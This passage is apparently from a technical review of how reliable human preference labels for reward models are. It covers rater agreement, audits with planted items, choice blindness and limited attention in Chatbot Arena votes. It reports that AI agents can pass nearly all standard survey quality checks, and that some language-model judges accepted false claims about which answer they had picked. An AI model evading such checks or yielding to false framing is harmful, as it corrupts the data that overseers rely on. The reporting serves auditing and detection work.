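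The raters make the same choice on every pair, so raw agreement is 100% and kappa, AC1 and alpha all equal 1, even though twenty labels are wrong. Hiring five more raters with the same habit wouldn't change any of this, and each rater would make the same choices again on a repeat test.

Now suppose one of the five starts reading to the end and gets all 100 pairs right. She agrees with each of her colleagues on only 80 pairs, and her kappa with them falls to 0.6 (if responses A and B win equally often). A majority vote still produces the same 20 wrong labels. If the laboratory ranks its raters by how often they agree with the majority, she comes last, and dropping the lowest-ranked rater would remove the only one who labeled those 20 pairs correctly.

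Agreement can also be low when every rater is careful. Suppose raters read every word of 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, both responses are correct, but one is brief and the other detailed. Sixty percent of raters always prefer the detailed one and 40% always prefer the brief one. Two raters picked at random therefore agree 52% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²). With the sides randomised, alpha is 0.04, about what coin-flipping would produce.

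None of these labels is wrong. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all of them would give the detailed responses a margin of 0.41, the log odds of a 60–40 split. If the laboratory first reduces each pair to its majority choice, it discards the minority's labels. With enough raters per pair, the detailed response then wins nearly every time, and the margin becomes much larger.

To find the unanimous errors, a laboratory has to know the right answer for some pairs or change how people take in the responses. For example, it could have a second group listen to a sample of responses, then inspect the endings of those that listeners rate much lower than readers do. To recognise the difference in taste, it needs each rater's choices across many pairs, which would show two groups that are each consistent.

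### Scores against comparisons

Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. Laboratories usually ask raters to compare responses, partly because they expect this to be easier than scoring each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested both methods on 720 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. The raters were 33 students in a graduate computer science course. Each student scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, choosing A, B or neither and saying how much better the winner was. Two students judged each pair.

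| Agreement between two raters | Scores from 1 to 5 | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences (A against B) | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa for preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the score or the strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev derived the preferences in the middle column from the scores. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Neither format shows clearly higher agreement, so the results don't support the belief that comparisons are more reliable.

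Individual students' answers also varied between formats. The preference implied by a student's scores matched the same student's direct comparison 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' comparisons matched each other. Full reversals, from A to B or B to A, were less common within one student (12%) than between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, but no student did the same task twice, and the repeated judgements in PRISM and PluriHarms suggest that some would have changed their answers even if the format had stayed the same.

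Raters mostly disagreed about different pairs in text and in audio. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous when its two raters' answers were at least three points apart. They found an overlap of 0.25 between the ambiguous pairs in text and those in audio, where 1 would mean identical sets. By a rough calculation, unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by 0.11 to 0.15, so some pairs do seem to be difficult in both formats. With only two raters per pair, a large gap also depends partly on who judged the pair, which would lower the overlap even if the same pairs were difficult in both.

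Removing the ambiguous items raised weighted kappa for the comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72, and Dsouza and Kovatchev call the remaining data high-quality. But removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement, whatever caused the disagreements. In the example of the skipped endings, this filter would keep all 20 wrong labels. It would also remove the pairs of brief and detailed responses on which raters had strong but opposing preferences.

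### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreement in two larger datasets and, with support from the datasets' creators, released each rater's individual labels. They say earlier public preference datasets had only one rater per pair or gave only a combined label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, and its creators had left pairs with high disagreement out of the original release.

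Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed on which response was better, unless every rater called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and listed the likely reasons. The table gives the main reasons other than refusals, and a pair can have several.

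| Likely reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common factor in disagreements in both datasets. Raters as a group favour longer responses, but individuals evidently differ in how much detail they want, so a preference for length is partly a shared bias and partly a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than noise. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request influence over 75% of disagreements.

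The method doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The researchers inferred the reasons from the texts and did not ask the raters. If one response was long and the other short, and one rater clicked without reading, the researchers would probably still attribute the disagreement to length. They agreed only moderately among themselves about the reasons, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also studied only pairs on which raters disagreed, and an error that every rater missed could not cause a disagreement. The 14% and 24% for errors include cases in which one rater caught a mistake and another did not, but they don't measure how many mistakes all the raters missed.

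### What reward models do with disagreement

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one version on the majority choice for each pair and another on every individual label. A reward model that reflects disagreement should give the two answers in a pair closer scores when people are divided over them.

The reward models barely distinguished pairs on which raters agreed from pairs on which they diverged. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices gave its preferred response an average win probability of 79% when the raters had agreed and 80% when they had diverged. Training on every label lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident about both kinds of pair but still did not separate them. On HelpSteer2, the margins were only slightly smaller for diverging pairs.

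In theory, training on every label should help, because a pair that splits raters evenly pulls the margin between the two scores towards zero. But the reward model has to predict the margin for new pairs from the text alone. If long answers usually win, it will probably score a long answer well ahead of a short one, even on prompts where many people would have preferred the short one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts two numbers for each response, an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The difference between responses A and B then follows a normal distribution with

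$$\text{mean} = \mu_A - \mu_B \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ allows for raters judging similar responses alike. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ until the predicted shares match those among the raters.

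Suppose A leads B by half a point and $\rho$ is zero. If both spreads are 0.2, the model predicts that half the raters will slightly prefer A and half will call it a tie. If both spreads are 1, it predicts that 24% will strongly prefer A and another 24% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the same margin in both cases.

The new model chose the raters' preferred response about as often as the ordinary one, 66% of the time on MultiPref, but it was better at identifying diverging pairs. Given one diverging pair and one on which raters agreed, it ranked the diverging pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did so 40 to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A third type of model, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, scored 65% on HelpSteer2.

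The gains are modest, and the spread does not show why raters disagree. Careless clicking, differences in taste and a hidden error that only some raters find can all widen it. An error that every rater misses does not widen it, so the model would learn a narrow spread for the 20 pairs with the skipped endings and give those wrong labels high confidence.

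## Audits of raters: planted test items and secretly swapped choices

A laboratory can also check raters without comparing them with each other. The table lists six tests it can use.

| Test | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer item | Careless judging, and a shared bias if the item is built to expose it | Carelessness on pairs harder than the item |
| Mismatched response, written for another prompt | Raters who don't read at all | Skimming, because the opening line is enough |
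| Repeated item | Random clicking and unsteady judgement | Any stable habit or bias |
| Reversed order | A habit of clicking on one side | A preference for length or tone, which moves with the response |
| Expert re-labelling of a sample | Errors that ordinary raters overlook | Biases that the experts share |
| Written reasons | Empty or irrelevant answers | Plausible reasons that the rater made up afterwards or took from a chatbot |

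Mismatched responses are easy to spot. Hosking's raters passed this test more than 97% of the time but still missed most of the false statements in confident text. A laboratory learns more from test items that resemble the real work, but someone has to write and verify them, and replace them once raters start to recognise them.

Repeated and reversed items are easier to prepare. A rater who clicks at random contradicts herself on about half of them. Planted repeats also avoid the doubts about the natural repeats in PRISM, because the laboratory can keep the texts identical and choose the time between them.

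Expert re-labelling is more practical for estimating the error rate of a whole project than of individual raters. If experts reject 20 of 100 randomly chosen labels, the project's error rate by their standard is probably between 13% and 29%. An equally rough estimate for each of 100 raters would take 10,000 expert judgements.

### A planted-item test in numbers

Suppose careful raters pass 95% of known-answer items and careless ones pass 75%. The laboratory gives everyone 20 items and flags anyone who fails four or more. If $q$ is a rater's chance of failing one item, and failures are independent, the chance of a flag is

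$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k} q^k (1-q)^{20-k}$$

This gives 77% when $q$ is 0.25 and 1.6% when $q$ is 0.05. A shorter test can catch as many careless raters only if it also flags far more of the careful ones.

| Items per rater | Failures that trigger a flag | Careless raters caught | Careful raters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 76% | 23% |
| 20 | 4 | 77% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 6 | 96% | 1.4% |

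The share of flagged raters who are actually careless depends on how common carelessness is. Among 1,000 raters of whom 100 are careless, the 20-item rule flags about 77 careless raters and 14 careful ones. If only 20 are careless, it flags about 16 of each, so about half of the flagged raters are careful.

The items also have to be hard enough that careless raters often fail them. If careless raters pass 90% of the items, the same rule catches only 13% of them. Twenty items is also a lot for casual workers. If one pair in 20 is planted, a rater has to judge 400 pairs to complete the test.

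The rule works least well when a rater's attention varies with the output. Consider a rater who fails 5% of items with short responses and 25% of items with long ones. On a test with ten of each, she has a 35% chance of being flagged. If the test flags her, the laboratory will probably discard all her labels, including the good ones on short responses. Otherwise it will keep her bad labels on long responses. The laboratory would do better to compare failure rates for short and long responses across all raters, which requires no extra test items.

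### Who gets checked, and how often

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) audited the work of 599 crowdworkers for *PrivacyAlign*. The workers compared messages drafted by AI assistants, marked leaks of private information and explained each judgement in writing. A language model scored how specific each explanation was and flagged poor ones. The researchers then reviewed raters with many flags by hand, and removed those whose work was poor and all their labels. They also removed clearly rushed work.

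Every explanation went through the automatic check, but people closely reviewed only some of the raters, which makes it hard to calculate an error rate from the results. If the language model flags 60 of 600 raters and reviewers confirm that 30 of them are careless, reporting that 5% of raters were careless assumes that none of the other 540 were. To test this, reviewers could check 60 of those 540, chosen at random. If three turn out to be careless, there are probably about 27 in the whole unflagged group, which would make the overall rate about 9.5%.

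The 599 raters supplied 3,516 retained annotations, or about six each, so a rater's flag rate is based on very few explanations. If the language model wrongly flags 10% of good explanations, 11% of careful raters will get at least two flags in six. The manual review should protect most of them if reviewers don't simply defer to the flags.

Tamber and colleagues also reviewed every annotation marked "unsure" and dropped it once they had confirmed it. This makes the training data cleaner but removes honest reports that a pair was hard to judge. Attention checks could not catch some errors, because raters saw the two messages but not the records the assistants had consulted. Raters noticed a missing fact mainly when the other message included it. If both messages left it out, even a perfectly careful rater had little chance of knowing.

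Error rates can also mislead when some raters face more planted items than others. Suppose a project has 90 careful raters and 10 careless ones, with the failure rates above. Supervisors already suspect the careless raters and give them 50 planted items each, while each careful rater gets five. The pooled failure rate is 15.5%, but the average over raters is 7%. Neither figure is quite right as an estimate of errors in the data. The laboratory should compute each rater's failure rate and weight it by the number of labels that rater supplied.

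More planted items can also work against busy raters. A careful person will fail about five items out of 100, so a fixed rule that flags anyone with at least four failures will wrongly flag 74% of careful people who have seen that many. The threshold has to rise with the number of items a rater has seen.

Using the same items to remove raters and to estimate the remaining errors makes the estimate too low. After the 20-item rule removes everyone with four or more failures, the careless raters who are left have failed 12% of their items on average, but they would still fail about 25% of a fresh set.

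### Raters who use AI to answer

Some raters have a chatbot do their work, as Cox's reporting on OpenAI's contractors showed. Online surveys provide the most detailed measurements of how common this is, and they recruit from some of the same platforms as research projects on preferences.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and logged what they copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdworking platform, but could not independently confirm that these participants had used AI. Requiring more than a single paste was reasonable, because people copy and paste for many reasons. *Recognising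 and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

The people suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. A minimum completion time would therefore miss most of them. Only 67.4% of them answered an easy comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right, so these participants may have used AI for the open questions and clicked through the rest without reading. A preference rater who worked this way would choose carelessly but submit a well-written explanation.

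When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were irrelevant or little more than "yes" or "no". Evidently, some workers give careless answers even without AI.

Programs can also complete a whole survey without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard quality checks. Researchers disagree about how common such programs are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the problem. One member of the Rothschild team works for Prolific and another has advised it. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, also by a team with ties to Prolific, found few AI agents in survey data so far. An outside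 researcher called the study rigorous but said that organised fraud by people was a broader problem.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, improved on earlier counts by first trying their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five tests that nearly everyone in this group passed and that commercial AI agents often failed. The ordinary attention check was not one of the five. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of these tests, compared with 6% of participants on Prolific, which is not significantly higher, and 41% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk. Some online failures will have come from people who looked up or pasted answers, so these are rates of suspicious responses, not of AI agents.

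One agent evaded every test, but its designer knew what the tests were, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Cost is a weaker deterrent in commercial rating. At $50 an hour, a person who took the survey in the typical 8.2 minutes would earn $6.83, more than the agent cost. Other agents are much cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents, some of which cost only the electricity to run, and found that no single check caught all of them.

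Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors caught simple AI use but did little better than chance when a program played a consistent person throughout. The results are compatible because Rilla and colleagues measured the distance between the average agent and the average person, and two groups can differ clearly on average even when many individual answers could come from either. A check like the one in *PrivacyAlign*, which scores how specific an explanation is, may even favour AI-written answers, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI wrote longer and more detailed answers than the others.

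Often a laboratory has only the raters' choices to work from. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find raters who copy a language model's choices. The laboratory has a language model label the same pairs, then groups together the pairs to which the model gave the same answer. Within a group, it scores each rater by how often she agrees with another rater on the same pair, minus how often her answer to one pair matches the other rater's answer to a different pair.

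Suppose honest raters choose A on 70% of the pairs where the model chose A, and agree with each other on 70% of those pairs. Their answers to two different pairs would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so an honest rater scores 12 points (70 − 58). A rater who copies the model chooses A every time. She also agrees with an honest colleague on 70% of the pairs, so her plain agreement rate is the same as an honest rater's. But her answers match the colleague's just as often on different pairs, so she scores zero.

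Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 real comparisons in which they replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some mostly gave the most common label. Their score ranked an honest rater above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% for plain agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, plain agreement fell to 40% or below, so it ranked cheats above honest raters more often than not. The test favoured the method in one respect, because the laboratory's labels came from the same model as the cheats' labels. With a different model, the method misses more of the copied pattern. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also had to treat all the original raters as honest.

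AI can influence labels without anyone cheating. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw a language model's suggested label before giving their own. The suggestions made these workers more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Raters share this bias because their suggestions come from the same source. Tamber and colleagues reduced the risk by showing an AI summary of the two messages only after a rater had committed to an answer. The summary listed what each message contained and gave no verdict.

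### Reasons for choices that raters never made

Even raters who write their own reasons may not know why they chose as they did. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method psychologists first used on photographs of faces. A participant picks the more attractive of two faces, then the experimenter secretly hands over the other photograph and asks why the participant chose it. Most people explain a choice they never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

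Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each of them to pick the better response in 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's public dataset. In ten of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them one response under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. In four of those ten trials, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. In one trial, a user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer in its place, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

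Wu then had language models trace each justification to one of the two responses and checked the results by hand.

| Content of the justification | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the response the participant had chosen | 69 | Praises details about Columbus that only the chosen response contains |
| Fits the response on the screen | 42 | Praises a list of steps that only the rejected response contains |
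| Too vague to trace | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications in the third row are the most troubling for an audit because they are specific and fit the text on the screen, but support the opposite of what the person chose. Justifications from undetected swaps looked the same as ordinary ones in length and timing.

The 69 in the second row suggest that many participants remembered something about the response they had preferred, even though they did not object. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in the final questionnaire. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said the response was not the one they had selected, so a complaint about its quality didn't count. Some participants may have assumed the website had made a mistake, or they had misclicked, and carried on. The 91% therefore measures how often people failed to object,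 and the share who noticed nothing must be lower.

The rate of missed swaps also doesn't measure how often labels are wrong. Participants had already chosen when the responses were swapped, so missing the swap doesn't show whether the choice was right or how carefully they had read. Someone who read both responses closely may not remember a moment later which of two similar, unfamiliar texts they picked. Wu argues that a rater who notices a swap and stays silent produces the same corrupted signal as one who notices nothing. But in an ordinary project nobody swaps the responses, and the label stays as the rater gave it. The experiment tests memory and self-monitoring after a choice, so it mainly weakens the case for audits that treat a good explanation as proof of a careful judgement.

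The effect may be smaller in professional work, because many rating screens keep both responses in view. Records of what raters read and when could make their written reasons more useful. If a rater cites a passage that she uncovered only after choosing, the reason is probably an afterthought. Laboratories should be wary of using swaps on live projects, since Wu cites earlier work in which people went on to prefer the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen.

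Automated judges can make the same mistake. Wu told fifteen language models that they had picked the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models could see their earlier answers. When the earlier answer contained only the choice and no reasoning, the share of false claims that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

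### Strain shared by many raters

A rater could pass all of these tests and still judge differently after a week of reading about abuse and self-harm. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that prolonged strain leads raters to favour responses that acknowledge the user's feelings at once and validate them without conditions. Raters who work for the same vendor on the same distressing material might shift in the same direction. The paper presents no results. Most evidence of psychological strain from work with distressing material comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little concerns preference rating.

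If $f$ is the share of labels that raters give under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a response by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured response a margin of 0.12. That is small, but it would recur on every prompt of the same kind, and further training can magnify it. With a penalty strength of 0.1 for drifting from the original model, a fully optimised language model would have 3.3 times the original odds of giving the favoured response instead of the other one.

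Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce the shift, because $f\delta$ doesn't depend on the number of raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions.

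| Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Raters increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content grows | Each rater's labels and exposure over time |
| The validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Model outputs |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Model outputs and details of rating conditions |
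| Affected models validate more and redirect less towards coping strategies or help | Same |
| Affected models answer ambiguous messages about self-harm with support more often than with a stock refusal | Same |

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly. A company could produce the other four patterns on purpose, through its instructions to raters or to the model, so finding them would not show that strain was the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that compares three versions of one public model, but it tests only whether their measures of the validating style are reliable.

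A proper audit would need rater IDs, timestamps, workloads, breaks and a record of what each person had recently read, including work on other projects. It would also need the dates of changes to the guidelines, the model and the vendor's policies, because these changes could also shift the labels. Where these records are missing, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest rough substitutes, such as the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work and the gaps between timestamps. If labels stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and guidelines, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

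An experiment would be more convincing than records alone. A laboratory whose raters already handle distressing prompts could give them all the same emotional-support pairs, randomly assigning some raters to judge the pairs before the distressing block and the others after it. If the second group chose the validating response more often, recent exposure would be the likely cause. This would test only the effect of a single session, so studying strain that builds up over months would still require long-term records.

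## A model of limited attention, tested on Chatbot Arena votes

Most of these audits need more than the raters' choices, such as planted items, timestamps or repeated pairs, but many preference datasets contain only the choices. Xing derives what can be learned from choices alone when raters attend more closely to some pairs than to others. Even with unlimited votes and a correct majority on every pair, a reward model can rank the responses in the wrong order.

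### Three unknowns behind one vote share

For each pair, Xing writes the log odds of choosing response A over response B as

$$\ell = \eta + m\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, meaning the one a rater would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier $m$ measures how strongly that difference affects the choice, and it is zero when raters notice none of it. The default $\eta$ covers anything that pulls raters toward one response regardless of its value, such as its screen position or formatting. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that $\eta$ is zero and $m$ is the same for every pair.

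The multiplier comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. Doubling the effort needed to get information halves the multiplier. The formula is derived for one rater facing one particular set of facts, and Xing assumes for simplicity that it also applies to overall vote shares.

Suppose 52.5% of raters choose A, which makes the log odds 0.1. At least four situations would produce that split.

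| Situation | Default | Multiplier | True difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal responses, read closely | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A much better, but the difference is hard to see | 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
| A much better, but the formatting favours B | −1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| B better, but the formatting favours A | 1.1 | 1 | −1 |

A million more votes would give a more precise estimate of the 52.5% but would not show which of the four explanations is correct, because each pair supplies one number and the formula has three unknowns. Xing proves more generally that for any true values and any multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the vote shares exactly. A larger reward model would not solve this problem, and neither would a prior assumption about the values, since any such assumption would fit the votes.

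If there are no defaults and the multiplier is above zero, the majority favours the better response, but the size of the difference remains unknown.

The proof lets every pair have its own default and its own multiplier, which is the least favourable case. A laboratory can average out a preference for the left-hand response by randomising the sides. It can also estimate the effect of formatting if it assumes that effect is the same everywhere, as Zilinskas and colleagues did for the French votes. But it can't justify such assumptions from the choices alone.

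### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

The ranking can still be wrong even if every majority is right. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C to one prompt have true values of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but attention differs between the pairs, and $e$ is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Multiplier | Log odds | Votes for the better response if $e$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
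| A over B | 1 | $e$ | $e$ | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | $e/2$ | $e$ | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | $5e$ | $5e$ | 88% |

This could happen if B and C follow the same outline and A takes a different approach. C's mistake would then stand out next to B, while A would be hard to compare with either.

Now fit a Bradley-Terry model with equally many votes on each pair. Only differences matter, so set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores $x$ for A and $y$ for B. Training stops when the pushes on each score cancel, which happens when the vote shares above the model's predictions balance those below. For A and for B, that means

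$$[\sigma(e) - \sigma(x-y)] + [\sigma(e) - \sigma(x)] = 0$$

$$-[\sigma(e) - \sigma(x-y)] + [\sigma(5e) - \sigma(y)] = 0$$

For a small number $t$, $\sigma(t)$ is close to $1/2 + t/4$. The halves cancel and the quarters divide out, which leaves

$$2x - y = 2e \qquad 2y - x = 4e$$

The left equation gives $y = 2x - 2e$. Substituting this into the right one gives $3x = 8e$, so

$$x = \frac{8e}{3} \qquad y = \frac{10e}{3}$$

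B ranks first, although most raters preferred A to B and A to C.

Counting wins gives the same result. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry fit orders the responses by their total wins. With $e$ at 0.4 and 100 votes per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 and C wins 40 + 12 = 52. B ranks first because its advantage over C is so easy to see. Solving the equations without the approximation gives scores of 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The fitted model therefore predicts that 53% of raters will choose B over A, although 60% chose A.

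The reversal occurs only under fairly specific conditions. It disappears once $e$ exceeds about 0.63, because raters at that point already choose B over C 96% of the time and B has few wins left to gain. It also depends on how many votes the laboratory collects on each pair. When $e$ is small, A comes first if there are more than twice as many votes on A against B as on each other pair. The example proves that uneven attention can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

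### The cycle condition

The example fails because no set of scores fits all three log odds at once. Bradley-Terry scores work like heights on a map. Someone who walks from A to B to C and back to A must end at the height where they started, so the differences along the way add up to zero:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

Xing shows that exact scores exist if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of compared responses. In the example the sum is $e + 5e - e = 5e$, so no exact scores exist. If raters had seen A's full advantage over C, with log odds of $6e$, the sum would be zero and scores of $6e$, $5e$ and 0 would fit exactly.

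This test does not detect uniform inattention. If the multiplier is the same for every pair, the loop adds up to $m(1 + 1 - 2) = 0$, and the fitted scores are the true values times $m$. Halving everyone's attention halves every reward margin but leaves the ranking unchanged. During reinforcement learning, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the original model, so a laboratory could compensate by adjusting the penalty.

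This holds only if inattention weakens all the log odds by the same factor. Random clicking by some raters doesn't quite do that, because it shrinks large log odds proportionally more than small ones. If 30% of raters click at random and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry model with true values of 2, 1 and 0, the log odds around the loop add up to about 0.15.

The test can miss a bias that raters share. Suppose raters give every bulleted response a bonus of half a point, whatever it is compared with. The bonus is added once and subtracted once around the loop, so it cancels, and the reward model includes it in the response's score. Raters who judge mainly by formatting can therefore still produce a dataset in which every loop adds up to zero.

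### What a vote is worth when attention is low

Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For one vote on a pair, with no default and a known multiplier, this is

$$I = m^2\, q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the probability of choosing A. Near an even split, halving the multiplier therefore leaves a quarter of the information, and cutting it to a tenth leaves a hundredth. The table shows what this means for two responses whose true values differ by one point.

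| Attention multiplier | Raters who choose the better response | Votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | about 108,000 |

Xing derives a minimum number of votes that any method would need. Here that minimum is roughly a third of the number in the table, so a better method than majority voting could reduce the votes needed by at most about two thirds.

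Because the information in each vote grows with the square of the multiplier, a laboratory can gain information by slowing raters down. Giving them twice as long per pair halves the number of votes, but total information still rises if the extra time raises the multiplier by more than 41%.

It also complicates the choice of pairs for further labelling. If raters split almost evenly on a pair because nobody can see the difference, more votes from equally hurried raters add almost nothing. Yet the ordinary Bradley-Terry model favours labelling such pairs, because under it a vote is most informative when raters are evenly split. Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety-related pairs, where a hidden difference is most plausible.

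### Looking for loops in Arena votes

Xing looked for broken loops in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as a single response with one score across all prompts. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing fitted scores to the 74 log odds and squared the residuals. The squared residuals, weighted by number of votes, made up 4.2% of the total. This cyclic share would be zero if the log odds around every loop summed to zero.

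Chance alone produces some of the cyclic share, because each pair has a limited number of votes. To find out how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, with as many votes per pair as in the real data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached the observed value in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008). A standard test of fit gave nearly the same result (p = 0.007). The votes are therefore unlikely to have come from any single list of scores.

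The departure is small, though. After a rough correction for noise, the scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in the win rate of an evenly matched pair. No individual loop stands out. The Bradley-Terry model describes Arena votes well, but not perfectly.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the effect became insignificant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties dilute the pattern with uninformative votes. But voters who can't see a difference will often call a tie, so leaving ties out removes many of the votes the theory is about. Chatbot Arena also counted ties as half a win for each model in its own ranking, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language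 Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

Pooling votes is a more serious problem. Suppose one voter ranks three models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. All three read carefully and never contradict themselves, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the log odds add up to 2.08. Pooling prompts can have the same effect if one model is better at code and another at poems. Xing acknowledges both possibilities and describes the finding as consistent with the attention mechanism but not unique evidence for it.

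Arena voters may well differ this much. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each of 115 arena voters. The average correlation between a voter's own ranking and the pooled ranking was only 0.04. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since one person casts few votes. When the researchers instead used Elo, a rating system from chess, the average correlation was 0.43.

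Splitting the votes by response length would help separate the explanations. If hidden differences cause the broken loops, the cyclic share should be larger among votes on long, technical answers than on short ones. There is less reason to expect that if the cause is a difference in taste between voters.

### Judging rotated bars

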